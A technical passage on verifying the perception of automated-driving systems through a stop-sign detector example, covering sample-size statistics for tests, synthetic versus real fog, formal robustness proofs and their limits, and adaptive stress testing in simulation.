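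A clean run is also a harsh criterion for a good detector. If the true miss rate is 2%, the detector still has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 pictures without a miss. Testers can allow some misses if they use more pictures:

| Misses allowed | Pictures needed to show at most 5% | Chance that a detector with 2% misses passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

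Testers have to choose a row beforehand. Suppose they plan to pass the detector if it misses nothing in 59 pictures, but they see one miss and then decide to add 34 more pictures and allow one miss in 93. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. If they stop at 59 pictures with one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 7.8%.

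### Correlated frames and many conditions

The formula assumes independent pictures, but frames from a video are far from independent. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is a public collection that matches Hawkins's pictures in size and number of classes, and its training pictures are grouped into tracks. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), each track has 30 pictures of one physical sign. Fifty-nine such pictures might therefore show only two signs. If the detector either finds each sign in every frame or misses it in every frame, the testers have effectively run two tests, and the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/2}$, or 78%. The safe practice is to count signs, or separate approaches to signs, instead of frames.

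Different signs in a test set may have been filmed on the same road, with the same camera and in the same weather. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of a traffic-sign system on four videos, one for each condition. The system's mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 61.2% in rain and 56.6% on unlit rural roads. With only one video per condition, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from darkness rather than the particular road.

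The number of conditions also complicates testing, because each of the 1,728 bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If 100 conditions had miss rates just above 5%, about five of them would pass. For 95% confidence that all the bounds hold together, testers can divide the 5% by 1,728, because the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. Each condition then needs 204 clean pictures, which raises the total to 352,512.

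Testing so many conditions also produces false failures. A detector that misses one sign in 1,000 under every condition is fifty times better than SR1 requires, yet with 59 pictures per condition it would miss at least one sign in about 99 of the 1,728 conditions. The engineers would then look for weaknesses that don't exist.

### Getting by with fewer pictures

Testers can merge conditions. If they use two levels each of rain and fog instead of four, 432 conditions remain, which need 25,488 pictures at 59 each. But a detector may then pass "medium or high fog" on pictures that mostly show medium fog.

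They can also spend their pictures according to exposure. If condition $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of all encounters with stop signs and the detector misses a share $p_i$ of them, its overall miss rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

A condition that occurs once in 10,000 encounters adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall miss rate, even if the detector misses every sign in it. Ten test pictures without a miss, which show a miss rate of at most 26%, might be enough for that condition. Using fewer pictures for rare conditions depends on knowing how often each condition occurs, and it conflicts with ISO's rule that no scenario may be systematically unacceptable for a specific vehicle, such as one kept in a foggy valley.

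Statistical models go further, because they use results from one condition to estimate another. In a logistic regression, for example, each feature value adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a miss:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_{\text{rain}} + b_{\text{fog}} + b_{\text{glare}} + b_{\text{light}} + b_{\text{obscuration}} + b_{\text{damage}}.$$

For the six features, this model has 16 numbers to estimate instead of 1,728 separate miss rates. Pictures of fog in daylight then help to predict misses in fog at night. But the model assumes that fog adds the same amount whether or not a branch also covers the sign, which is doubtful for the combinations that worry the experts. Adding a term for every pair of values raises the count to 109 and still leaves out effects that arise only when three features combine. Testers who rely on such a model should hold out some three-way combinations and check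 its predictions against them.

### What real weather does to detectors

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 pictures of clear daytime driving. They then tested them on real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, without any further training. The detectors looked for cars, buses, trucks and people. The table gives each one's mean average precision on clear days and the relative drop in each condition:

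| Detector | Clear days | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector performed worst at night, and the type of object affected performance as much as the weather did. YOLO11m's score at night fell by 22% for cars and 91% for trucks.

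YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than on clear days, which the study's formula records as a drop of zero. Fog is unlikely to help a camera. More plausibly, the two datasets differ in their streets, cameras and traffic, and the foggy scenes happened to be easier. The same differences must affect the results for the other conditions, so the 54% figure for night does not measure the effect of darkness alone.

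Some of the groups are also small. The night pictures contain 22 trucks, and each of the three YOLO detectors found five of them. With so few trucks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%.

Despite these doubts, there is still good reason to report results separately for each condition. YOLO11m averages 0.51 over the four bad conditions but scores only 0.32 at night. *AegisBench* (2026), which concerns aerial search and rescue, reports a starker contrast. Three person detectors lose at most 11% of their recall in rain but all of it in low light.

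Taylor and colleagues used miss rates at a fixed threshold, which are closer to what a safety case needs. They took a pretrained YOLO detector and set a limit of 20% missed objects. With one confidence threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. At night, on another dataset, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and getting back within the limit produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture, too many for any car to drive on. A condition passes only if the detector meets the limits on misses and false alarms at the same threshold. The car must also identify which weather it is in, and the project's camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

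*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qualcomm system that combines a camera with a laser scanner, and reports that it missed 0.49% of signs over 221,068 driving sequences. On a smaller set chosen for difficult scenes, the detector had a recall of 0.73 before tracking. The two figures measure different things on different roads, so a safety case that quoted either without its test conditions would be misleading. The paper also reports that an earlier version, trained on a public European dataset, fell from an average precision of 0.55 on that dataset to 0.38 on Qualcomm's own images, although the sensors had the same configuration.

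### Artificial fog and simulated roads

It is hard to photograph 59 half-hidden stop signs in thick fog at night, so Hawkins's testers add the missing features to existing pictures. Their haze limit for the detector is 0.5 on an artificial scale, which is of little use to the vehicle engineers until somebody converts it into metres of visibility.

There is reason to be careful with artificial fog in particular. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared many models that label every pixel of a street scene. They tested each model on pictures with 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur and snow, and on real pictures of bad conditions. They then computed the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement along a straight line and 0 none:

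| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy in general, though not for every type. That conclusion is fair for choosing between models, since a high correlation means that models that do well on artificial snow tend to do well on real snow. It doesn't help much with setting a pass criterion, because the correlation could be perfect even if every model missed twice as many signs in real snow as in artificial snow.

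Verification depends on whether this detector fails on the artificial picture when it would fail on the real one. How lifelike the picture looks to a person is a poor guide to this. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) cites evidence that popular scores of visual similarity correlate poorly with performance on the task, and it distinguishes them from measures made for the system under test. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) introduces 105,500 artificial pictures of German signs and judges their realism by using them as training data and comparing them with the real benchmark. Training results are not quite the right evidence either, because pictures good enough to train a network to recognise signs can still be too easy as a test.

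Paired pictures give more direct evidence. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) runs three perception systems, with unchanged settings, on a real driving dataset and on a virtual copy in which the camera follows the same path frame by frame. For the stop-sign detector, testers could photograph the same signs on a clear day and in fog, add artificial fog to the clear pictures, and compare the detector's results in real and artificial fog pair by pair. The dangerous pairs are those in which the detector finds the sign in artificial fog but misses it in real fog. If there are many, passing a test on artificial pictures proves little, however many pictures the testers generate. They should repeat the comparison when the detector changes, because a new network may react to different details of the fog.

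Simulation adds moving traffic and lets testers see whether the car stops, but it also adds sources of error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that differences between simulation and reality can change the verdicts of individual tests. Some simulators also give different results when testers repeat the same run. A single simulated stop at a foggy junction is therefore weak evidence that the car would stop again in the same simulation, and weaker evidence that it would stop on a real road.

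### How a good result can mislead

A test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose twenty versions of the detector each have a true miss rate of 5% and their misses are independent. The chance that at least one version misses nothing in the same 59 pictures is about 63%, and if the developers release that version, its perfect result is mostly luck. Real versions resemble each other, which lowers this chance, but developers also learn from each failure which pictures to prepare for. A score that keeps rising on the old pictures but not on new ones is a sign of this problem. One precaution is to withhold the test labels from developers. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) describes a collection that includes 10,544 test pictures released without their labels.

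Leakage occurs when test pictures, or near copies of them, end up in the training data. Hawkins's developers set aside 20% of the pictures in each class for their internal tests. If they drew those pictures individually from tracks of 30, almost every test picture would have near copies in the training set. Splitting the data by physical sign avoids this, because all pictures of one sign then fall on the same side of the split. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) split its Slovenian collection this way.

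*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes a way to detect existing leakage between training and test data. The researchers deliberately leaked test pictures into the training data, first 10% and then 20%. Each step raised the detector's scores by more than 12% when the original split was clean, but never by more than 5% when it already had leaks. A small rise therefore suggests that the original split had leaks.

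Label errors can create false failures or hide real ones. If 1% of the labels are wrong in a way that makes the detector appear to miss something, a condition with 59 pictures has about a 45% chance of containing at least one false failure. The testers will investigate, find the bad label and discount the failure. But if a labeller and the detector both miss the same half-hidden sign in fog, the test records a pass, which the testers are much less likely to investigate.

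Labelling rules can have the same effect as labelling errors. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), the annotators marked a sign only if at least half of it was visible, so a detector's score would not drop even if it missed every sign that was more than half covered. To find such gaps, a second team has to relabel a random sample that includes cases the detector passed.

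Even with correct labels, a weak subgroup can disappear into a good average, as it can under MLR1. Upper bounds for each condition help to expose it, as in this invented report on 671 stop signs:

| Condition | Signs | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Thick fog | 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| Thick fog, dark, half-hidden sign | 12 | 0 | 22% |
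| All together | 671 | 1 | 0.7% |

Thick fog fails the 5% criterion, and the hardest condition has no recorded misses mainly because the testers tried it only twelve times. The bottom row would look excellent if it were reported alone.

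## Proving that bounded input changes cannot alter the output

Testing leaves gaps between the tested conditions, such as between two levels of brightness, and testing more levels only narrows them. For some requirements, engineers can close the gaps completely with formal verification, which means proving that no input in a stated set changes the output. Researchers have mostly applied it to the requirement that small changes to a picture must not alter the network's output.

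### Local robustness

A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at a picture $x$ with radius $e$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert \le e:\quad \operatorname{class}(x') = \operatorname{class}(x).$$

The property is "local" because it concerns one picture and those close to it. Which pictures count as close depends on the distance measure. The usual measure is the largest change in any single value, which lets every pixel value move by up to $e$ independently of the others. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 2/255 allows each value to move two steps, which is too little for a person to notice. Euclidean distance instead limits the total change, which may be concentrated in one pixel or spread over all of them.

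A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one or two steps either way, there are $5^{3072}$ pictures within the radius, a number with over 2,000 digits. That is too many to test one at a time, so a proof has to cover them all together.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

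ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Let $y$ be the score for "stop sign" minus the score for "no sign", so the network reports a stop sign when $y$ is above 0. At the point (0.8, 0.3), the two units output 0.5 and 0.1, and $y = 0.45$. The problem is to find how far both inputs can move before the answer might change.

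Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, works out the range of each quantity in turn. For $e = 0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.3, and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is at most 0.3. In the worst case $y = 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, which is above 0, so the network is robust at this radius.

For $e = 0.2$ the same calculation gives $0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.15$, but this doesn't mean the network fails. The first unit reaches its minimum of 0.1 only when $x_1 = 0.6$, and the second reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when $x_1 = 1.0$. The calculation bounds each unit separately even though they share the same inputs, so it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together.

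Linear bound propagation keeps track of the inputs by enclosing each unit between straight lines. At $e = 0.2$ the first unit always receives a positive number, so ReLU changes nothing. The second receives some $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ between $-0.3$ and 0.5. Over that range the graph of ReLU has a bend, and the straight line joining its two ends never lies below it:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le 0.625\,(z + 0.3).$$

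Substituting this line for the second unit gives

$$y \ge (x_1 - x_2) - 0.3125\,(x_1 + x_2 - 0.7),$$

which is smallest at (0.6, 0.5), where it equals $-0.025$. That is much closer than $-0.15$ but still not a proof.

The remaining error comes from the bend, so the next step is to split the problem there:

- If $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, the second unit outputs 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.1.
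- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, then $y = 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 0.5$, which is at least 0.05.

Both cases stay above 0, so the network is robust at $e = 0.2$. The value 0.05 is the true minimum, because the network reaches it at (0.6, 0.5).

At $e = 0.3$ the property is false. The point (0.5, 0.6) lies within the radius and gives $y = -0.05$, and one counterexample is enough to disprove the property. The output is lower still at (0.6, 0.6), where $y = -0.1$, and a tester who tried only the four corners of the square would have missed that point.

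| Radius $e$ | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from straight lines | True minimum of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

(At 0.3 the first unit has a bend too, and the line beneath it can have any slope from 0 to 1. The table uses the best slope.)

The network is robust at every radius below 0.225. Interval bounds can prove this only for radii below 0.15, and straight-line bounds only for radii below 0.19. Both methods can underestimate the robust radius but never overestimate it, so the network may be robust even where a proof fails.

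### From two cases to billions

An exact solver turns the question round and looks for a counterexample. For the network above at $e = 0.2$, it would look for numbers that satisfy

$$0.6 \le x_1 \le 1.0,\quad 0.1 \le x_2 \le 0.5,\quad y \le 0,$$

together with the equations of the network. If no such numbers exist, the property holds.

Guy Katz and colleagues published an influential solver of this kind, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows mismatches between a unit's input and output, fixes them one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only when the fixes keep failing. It was tested on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that produce turn advice for aircraft to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished,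 according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

Thirty units with a bend in range allow over a billion combinations of cases, and image networks have many thousands of units. Branch and bound avoids checking most of these combinations. The tool starts with linear bounds for the whole problem, which are quick to compute. If they aren't enough, it splits one unit into two cases and computes bounds for each. It discards every part whose lower bound is above 0 and keeps splitting the rest. The leading tools in the competition do this on graphics processors, which handle many parts at once. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make the final bound as tight as possible.

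Most tools first search for a counterexample by changing the picture step by step in whatever direction lowers the correct score. This is quick and often makes a proof attempt unnecessary. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends the same order for a whole project, with formal verification only after the search for failures finds none.

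A local proof must be redone for every new picture, which is a serious drawback for a car that takes 30 pictures a second. One way to avoid this is to bound how fast the output can change anywhere. In the small network, moving each input by at most $e$ changes what each unit receives by at most $2e$, so $y$ changes by at most $2e + 0.5 \times 2e = 3e$. Any point with output $y$ above 0 is therefore robust at every radius below $y/3$. For (0.8, 0.3) this gives 0.15, the same limit as intervals, but needs only one division.

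### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks, but its guarantees are not certain. Engineers make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, run the network on every copy, and report the class it predicts most often. This majority vote is a new classifier built on top of the network.

A short move of the original picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a class with a large majority in one cannot lose it in the other. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter made this exact in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

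$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.975)$ is about 1.96. The distance $R$ is the certified radius.

The theorem is exact, but $p$ is unknown, so engineers have to estimate it from samples. Suppose the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as a stop sign. By the same reasoning as for the 59 clean pictures, $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or about 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is then about 0.62. Testing 100,000 copies, again with no errors, would raise it only to about 0.95.

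A radius of 0.62, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small image, allows each value to change by nearly three brightness steps. Over a camera frame of a million pixels, the same radius allows less than a tenth of a step per value. Networks tolerate stronger noise on larger images, which partly makes up for the difference.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random draws gave a misleading estimate, so engineers who issue 10,000 such certificates should allow for about ten wrong ones. It does not measure how often the car misses signs on the road. The certificate applies to the vote, not the network alone, so the car would have to run the vote while driving. With 1,000 copies of each frame at 30 frames a second, the network would have to run 30,000 times a second. A vote with fewer copies is faster but more often has no clear winner.

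### What tools could prove in 2026

The competition gives every tool the same instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, on hardware of equal cost. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the instances come from one set of small text classifiers. α,β-CROWN settled all of those and 91% of the rest.

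The results for individual sets say more about what makes a proof hard. These are for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generator of road pictures with a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
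| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verification tools could nearly always handle a generator with up to 68 million parameters because only five inputs varied, but they left 77 of 200 problems unsolved for much smaller transformers, which had 3,072 varying inputs and more complicated arithmetic. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal checks could handle either few neurons or few varying inputs. The VGG-16 result shows that the limit on neurons has risen considerably, though some of its 18 problems changed only a single pixel.

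The results in the traffic-sign row are discouraging for a stop-sign detector. The three networks restrict some of their internal numbers to +1 and −1, which suits small onboard computers. They classify between 82% and 96% of German test pictures correctly. For each network, the proposers picked three pictures and five radii from 1 to 15, apparently measured in brightness steps. No tool proved any of the resulting 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

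The set of instances closest to the stop-sign detector used a simplified version of YOLO, the family of detectors that Hawkins chose for that case. α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of the 72 instances that at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence. The property did not require the box to stay in the right place, so a proof would support SR1 but not SR3, the 1.2-metre limit on position.

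None of these shares gives the proportion of ordinary pictures on which a network is provably robust, because the proposers often removed the easy cases. For that, Ladner and colleagues report results on 10,000 test pictures per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each picture. The developers had trained these networks specifically to make proofs possible:

| Pictures and radius | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
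|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. With the same architecture, training for a radius of eight brightness steps instead of two lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. A detector that is right 57% of the time is useless in a car, even if every answer comes with a proof.

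### When the prover is wrong

Verification tools are programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. Some of these were answers of "false" without a valid counterexample, rather than false proofs. But false proofs can be identified in the competition only if somebody produces a counterexample, so some probably go unnoticed.

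On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than any other tool. This may be real progress, but the set's proposers had already removed most pictures with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared every instance proved would face little risk of contradiction. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers that bound how fast the output can change. It presents a certifier that is itself formally verified. Tools could also output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, which the competition's organisers name as a long-term goal. Until tools routinely do this, a safety case that relies on a certificate should at least report that two independently written tools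 agree.

Rounding causes a subtler error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds at every step and may add numbers in a different order. This is harmless when the smallest possible score is 0.05 above the threshold, as in the worked example, but not when it is a ten-millionth above. A cautious engineer would require a margin larger than the rounding error on the car's chip.

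### Haze instead of pixel noise

Two brightness steps in every pixel do not correspond to any kind of weather. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, therefore described a method for checking changes with a physical meaning, namely haze, blur and contrast. Their formula for haze mixes each pixel $x$ with a fog colour $C$:

$$x' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the picture is clear, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it shows only fog. With white fog, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ changes a black pixel by about 127 brightness steps, far more than the radii above allow. But only $\varepsilon$ varies, so the hazy pictures form a straight line from the clear picture to the blank one. A solver can search that line for any point where the class changes.

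DeepCert can also search by testing. It tries a haze level halfway between 0 and 1, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval to find where the network starts to fail. This works if a network that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. Testing and proof gave the same limit for the 30 traffic signs that the researchers checked both ways, but not for one CIFAR-10 picture. Testing found the first failure at a haze level of 0.365, but the solver found one at 0.072. The network gave the right answer again at 0.18, then failed again at a higher level. The halving search missed the failure at 0.072 because the network gave the right answer at 0.25, so the search skipped all lower levels.

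Paterson and colleagues also found that robustness to pixel noise doesn't predict robustness to haze. For one sign, two networks failed at the same tiny pixel radius, but one withstood haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23. For another sign, the network that was more robust to pixel noise was less robust to haze. Developers therefore cannot assume that training for small pixel radii improves robustness to haze.

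Hawkins used DeepCert in the stop-sign case, where the network met the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to 0.5 on the haze scale. This is most likely a test result, not a proof. The selected network is called "Model 3b", and the DeepCert paper reports only tests for its network of that name and gives proofs only for much smaller networks. The solver also checks one image at a time, while mean average precision is calculated over a whole collection of images.

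A rough calculation can translate the limit of 0.5 into metres. In even fog, the share of light that reaches the camera directly falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% remains. If half the light from a sign at distance $d$ gets through, then

$$\text{visibility} = d \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.5} \approx 4.3\,d.$$

For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. When visibility is 200 metres, the haze falls to the 0.5 limit only when the sign is 46 metres away, which is just enough distance for a car at 70 km/h to stop. In thicker fog the car would have to drive more slowly or hand over control. Vehicle engineers can use a limit like this, provided that real fog affects the detector in the same way as the formula's haze.

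For other physical changes, proofs so far cover only very small ranges. One set of 100 instances in the 2026 competition concerns a camera moving in an indoor scene, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far less than a windscreen vibrates.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies only to a stated set of inputs around one test picture, and the car's camera will never capture that exact picture. As the car approaches a sign, the edge between the sign's red face and white border shifts by a pixel between frames, and the pixel values along that edge can change by a hundred steps or more. A change that large puts the new frame outside the set that engineers certified for the old one. Proofs for 10,000 test pictures therefore cover only 10,000 small neighbourhoods, and engineers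 must still estimate the detector's performance outside them by sampling.

A proof also does not cover changes outside the specified set, such as a branch across the sign when the set contains only haze, or a photograph of a sign on a bus when it contains only pixel noise.

A network can also be robust and wrong, because the definition requires the same class throughout the set but doesn't require that class to be correct. A network that reports a stop sign for every input is perfectly robust. Paterson and colleagues found a milder case, in which their two most accurate networks recognised 50 km/h signs at almost any level of haze because both assigned a completely blank picture to that class. An engineer could truthfully certify that either network is robust to haze on such a sign, but the network would also report a 50 km/h limit when the camera showed only fog.

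That example also shows that a larger radius isn't always better. Once the fog hides the sign completely, the correct output is that no sign is visible, so a proof that the output stays the same up to $\varepsilon = 1$ would reveal a fault. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide where the correct output changes, because a solver can't determine this.

### How much testing a proof replaces

Defenders of formal methods can reply that every kind of evidence has limits, and that a proof does remove one class of failure. For the inputs it covers, it rules out both the failures on the list and those nobody has imagined, such as the gap at a haze level of 0.072, so testers can spend their time on other inputs.

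Such proofs can greatly reduce the number of test pictures needed. The stop-sign case has four levels of fog, which multiply the number of conditions by four. If a tool could prove, for each clear picture, that the detector finds the sign at every haze level up to the limit, the testers would no longer need separate pictures for each fog level. At 59 pictures per condition, the total would fall from 101,952 to 25,488. If all 59 pictures in a condition passed, the testers could be 95% confident that haze of this kind could hide at most 5% of such signs. This result is stronger than four separate tests because it also covers every level in between.

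But the saving depends on how well the haze formula matches real fog. If real fog affects the detector differently, as the results of Agnihotri and colleagues suggest it may, the testers still need expensive photographs of signs in real fog. The saving is even smaller for pixel noise, because a computer can produce noisy copies of a picture at almost no cost. In both cases the proof mainly replaces cheap tests, and the testers still have to collect pictures of enough different signs to find out how well the detector handles a new one.

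Proofs provide much stronger support for components with few inputs. One set in the competition contains control networks with two to six inputs, whose properties must hold throughout a bounded range of states, not just near chosen points. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. If the range includes every state the system can reach, a proof covers the whole operating domain for that property, and further tests of the same property on the same network would add almost nothing. No comparable list of ranges describes every picture of a street, so proofs for a camera-based detector are useful where a requirement names a bounded change and somebody has checked the formula for that change against real pictures.

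## Searching for failure modes nobody has listed

Tests and proofs start from a written requirement, so they rarely reveal a failure mode that nobody has written down. To find one, developers have to expose the detector to situations that were not chosen to test a known weakness, and somebody has to notice when it fails. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) link the interest in such searches to the fact that image networks cannot be tested completely.

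### What each method takes for granted

ISO's 2019 specification lists twelve methods for evaluating the risk that remains from unknown scenarios. One of them, checking that parts of the architecture are independent, is not a search. The other eleven differ in how much testers must settle before they begin:

| Methods on ISO's list | What testers must settle or assume in advance |
|---|---|
| Long-term vehicle tests, fleet tests | Where to drive, and how anyone will notice a failure |
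| Tests derived from field experience | That the new system fails in the same ways as earlier ones |
| Comparison with existing systems | That the other system is right where this one is wrong |
| Randomized inputs, noise injection | Which changes to generate, and which outputs count as wrong |
| Test cases from technical analysis and error guessing (in the loop or in the vehicle), corner cases and misuse, selected simulations, worst-case analysis | Roughly where the system is weak |

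Long-term and fleet tests assume the least because the situations come from real driving, but they are slow. If a failure mode appears on average once in 100,000 km, ten cars that each drive 300 km a day will take about a month to encounter it. The methods in the bottom row are faster because an engineer has already guessed where to look. Five of the twelve methods rely on such guesses, which is a lot for a list meant to address unknown scenarios.

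ISO gives the example of an image-recognition simulation that puts extra weight on challenging scenarios. This finds failures sooner, but testers can't treat the number of failures found as a failure rate on the road.

### Steering a simulation towards a crash

Random simulation mostly produces uneventful driving. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, instead searches for the most likely way to make the system fail. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It works like this:

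1. The testers supply a simulator and define failure, here any collision with a pedestrian.
2. At each time step, a search program chooses everything that would otherwise be left to chance, namely the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the car's sensors.
3. The program loses points for each unlikely choice.
4. If the run ends without a collision, it loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
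5. The program repeats this many times and learns which choices lose the fewest points.

"Likely" here means likely according to the testers' model of pedestrians, who on average keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Koren and colleagues compared two search programs. One used tree search, which explores random branches and concentrates on the promising ones, and the other used reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to make the choices. Both found collisions in all three set-ups:

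| Set-up | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the car's path | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian starting farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

The paper reports that reinforcement learning used less than 1% of the computation that tree search did. This holds for the top and bottom rows of its table, but the figure in the middle row is 43%. The tree-search figures also cover 100 runs, so a single run used much less computation than the table shows.

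Only the collision with the pedestrian who started farther back pointed to a fault in the car. The driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road, so it reacted too late to a person walking out from the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb. However, they had built the driving program themselves and knew that it ignored people off the road. The experiment is good evidence that the search can recover a fault, but it did not uncover one they didn't already know about.

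In the other two set-ups, the pedestrian was to blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports the same tendency in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 failures from the ordinary search were of one type, a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped. The researchers then gave the program a bonus for failures that differed from its earlier ones. Of the 25 failures it returned this time, 15 were of the old type, four involved a car that braked too little for a pedestrian, and six involved one car following the other too closely.

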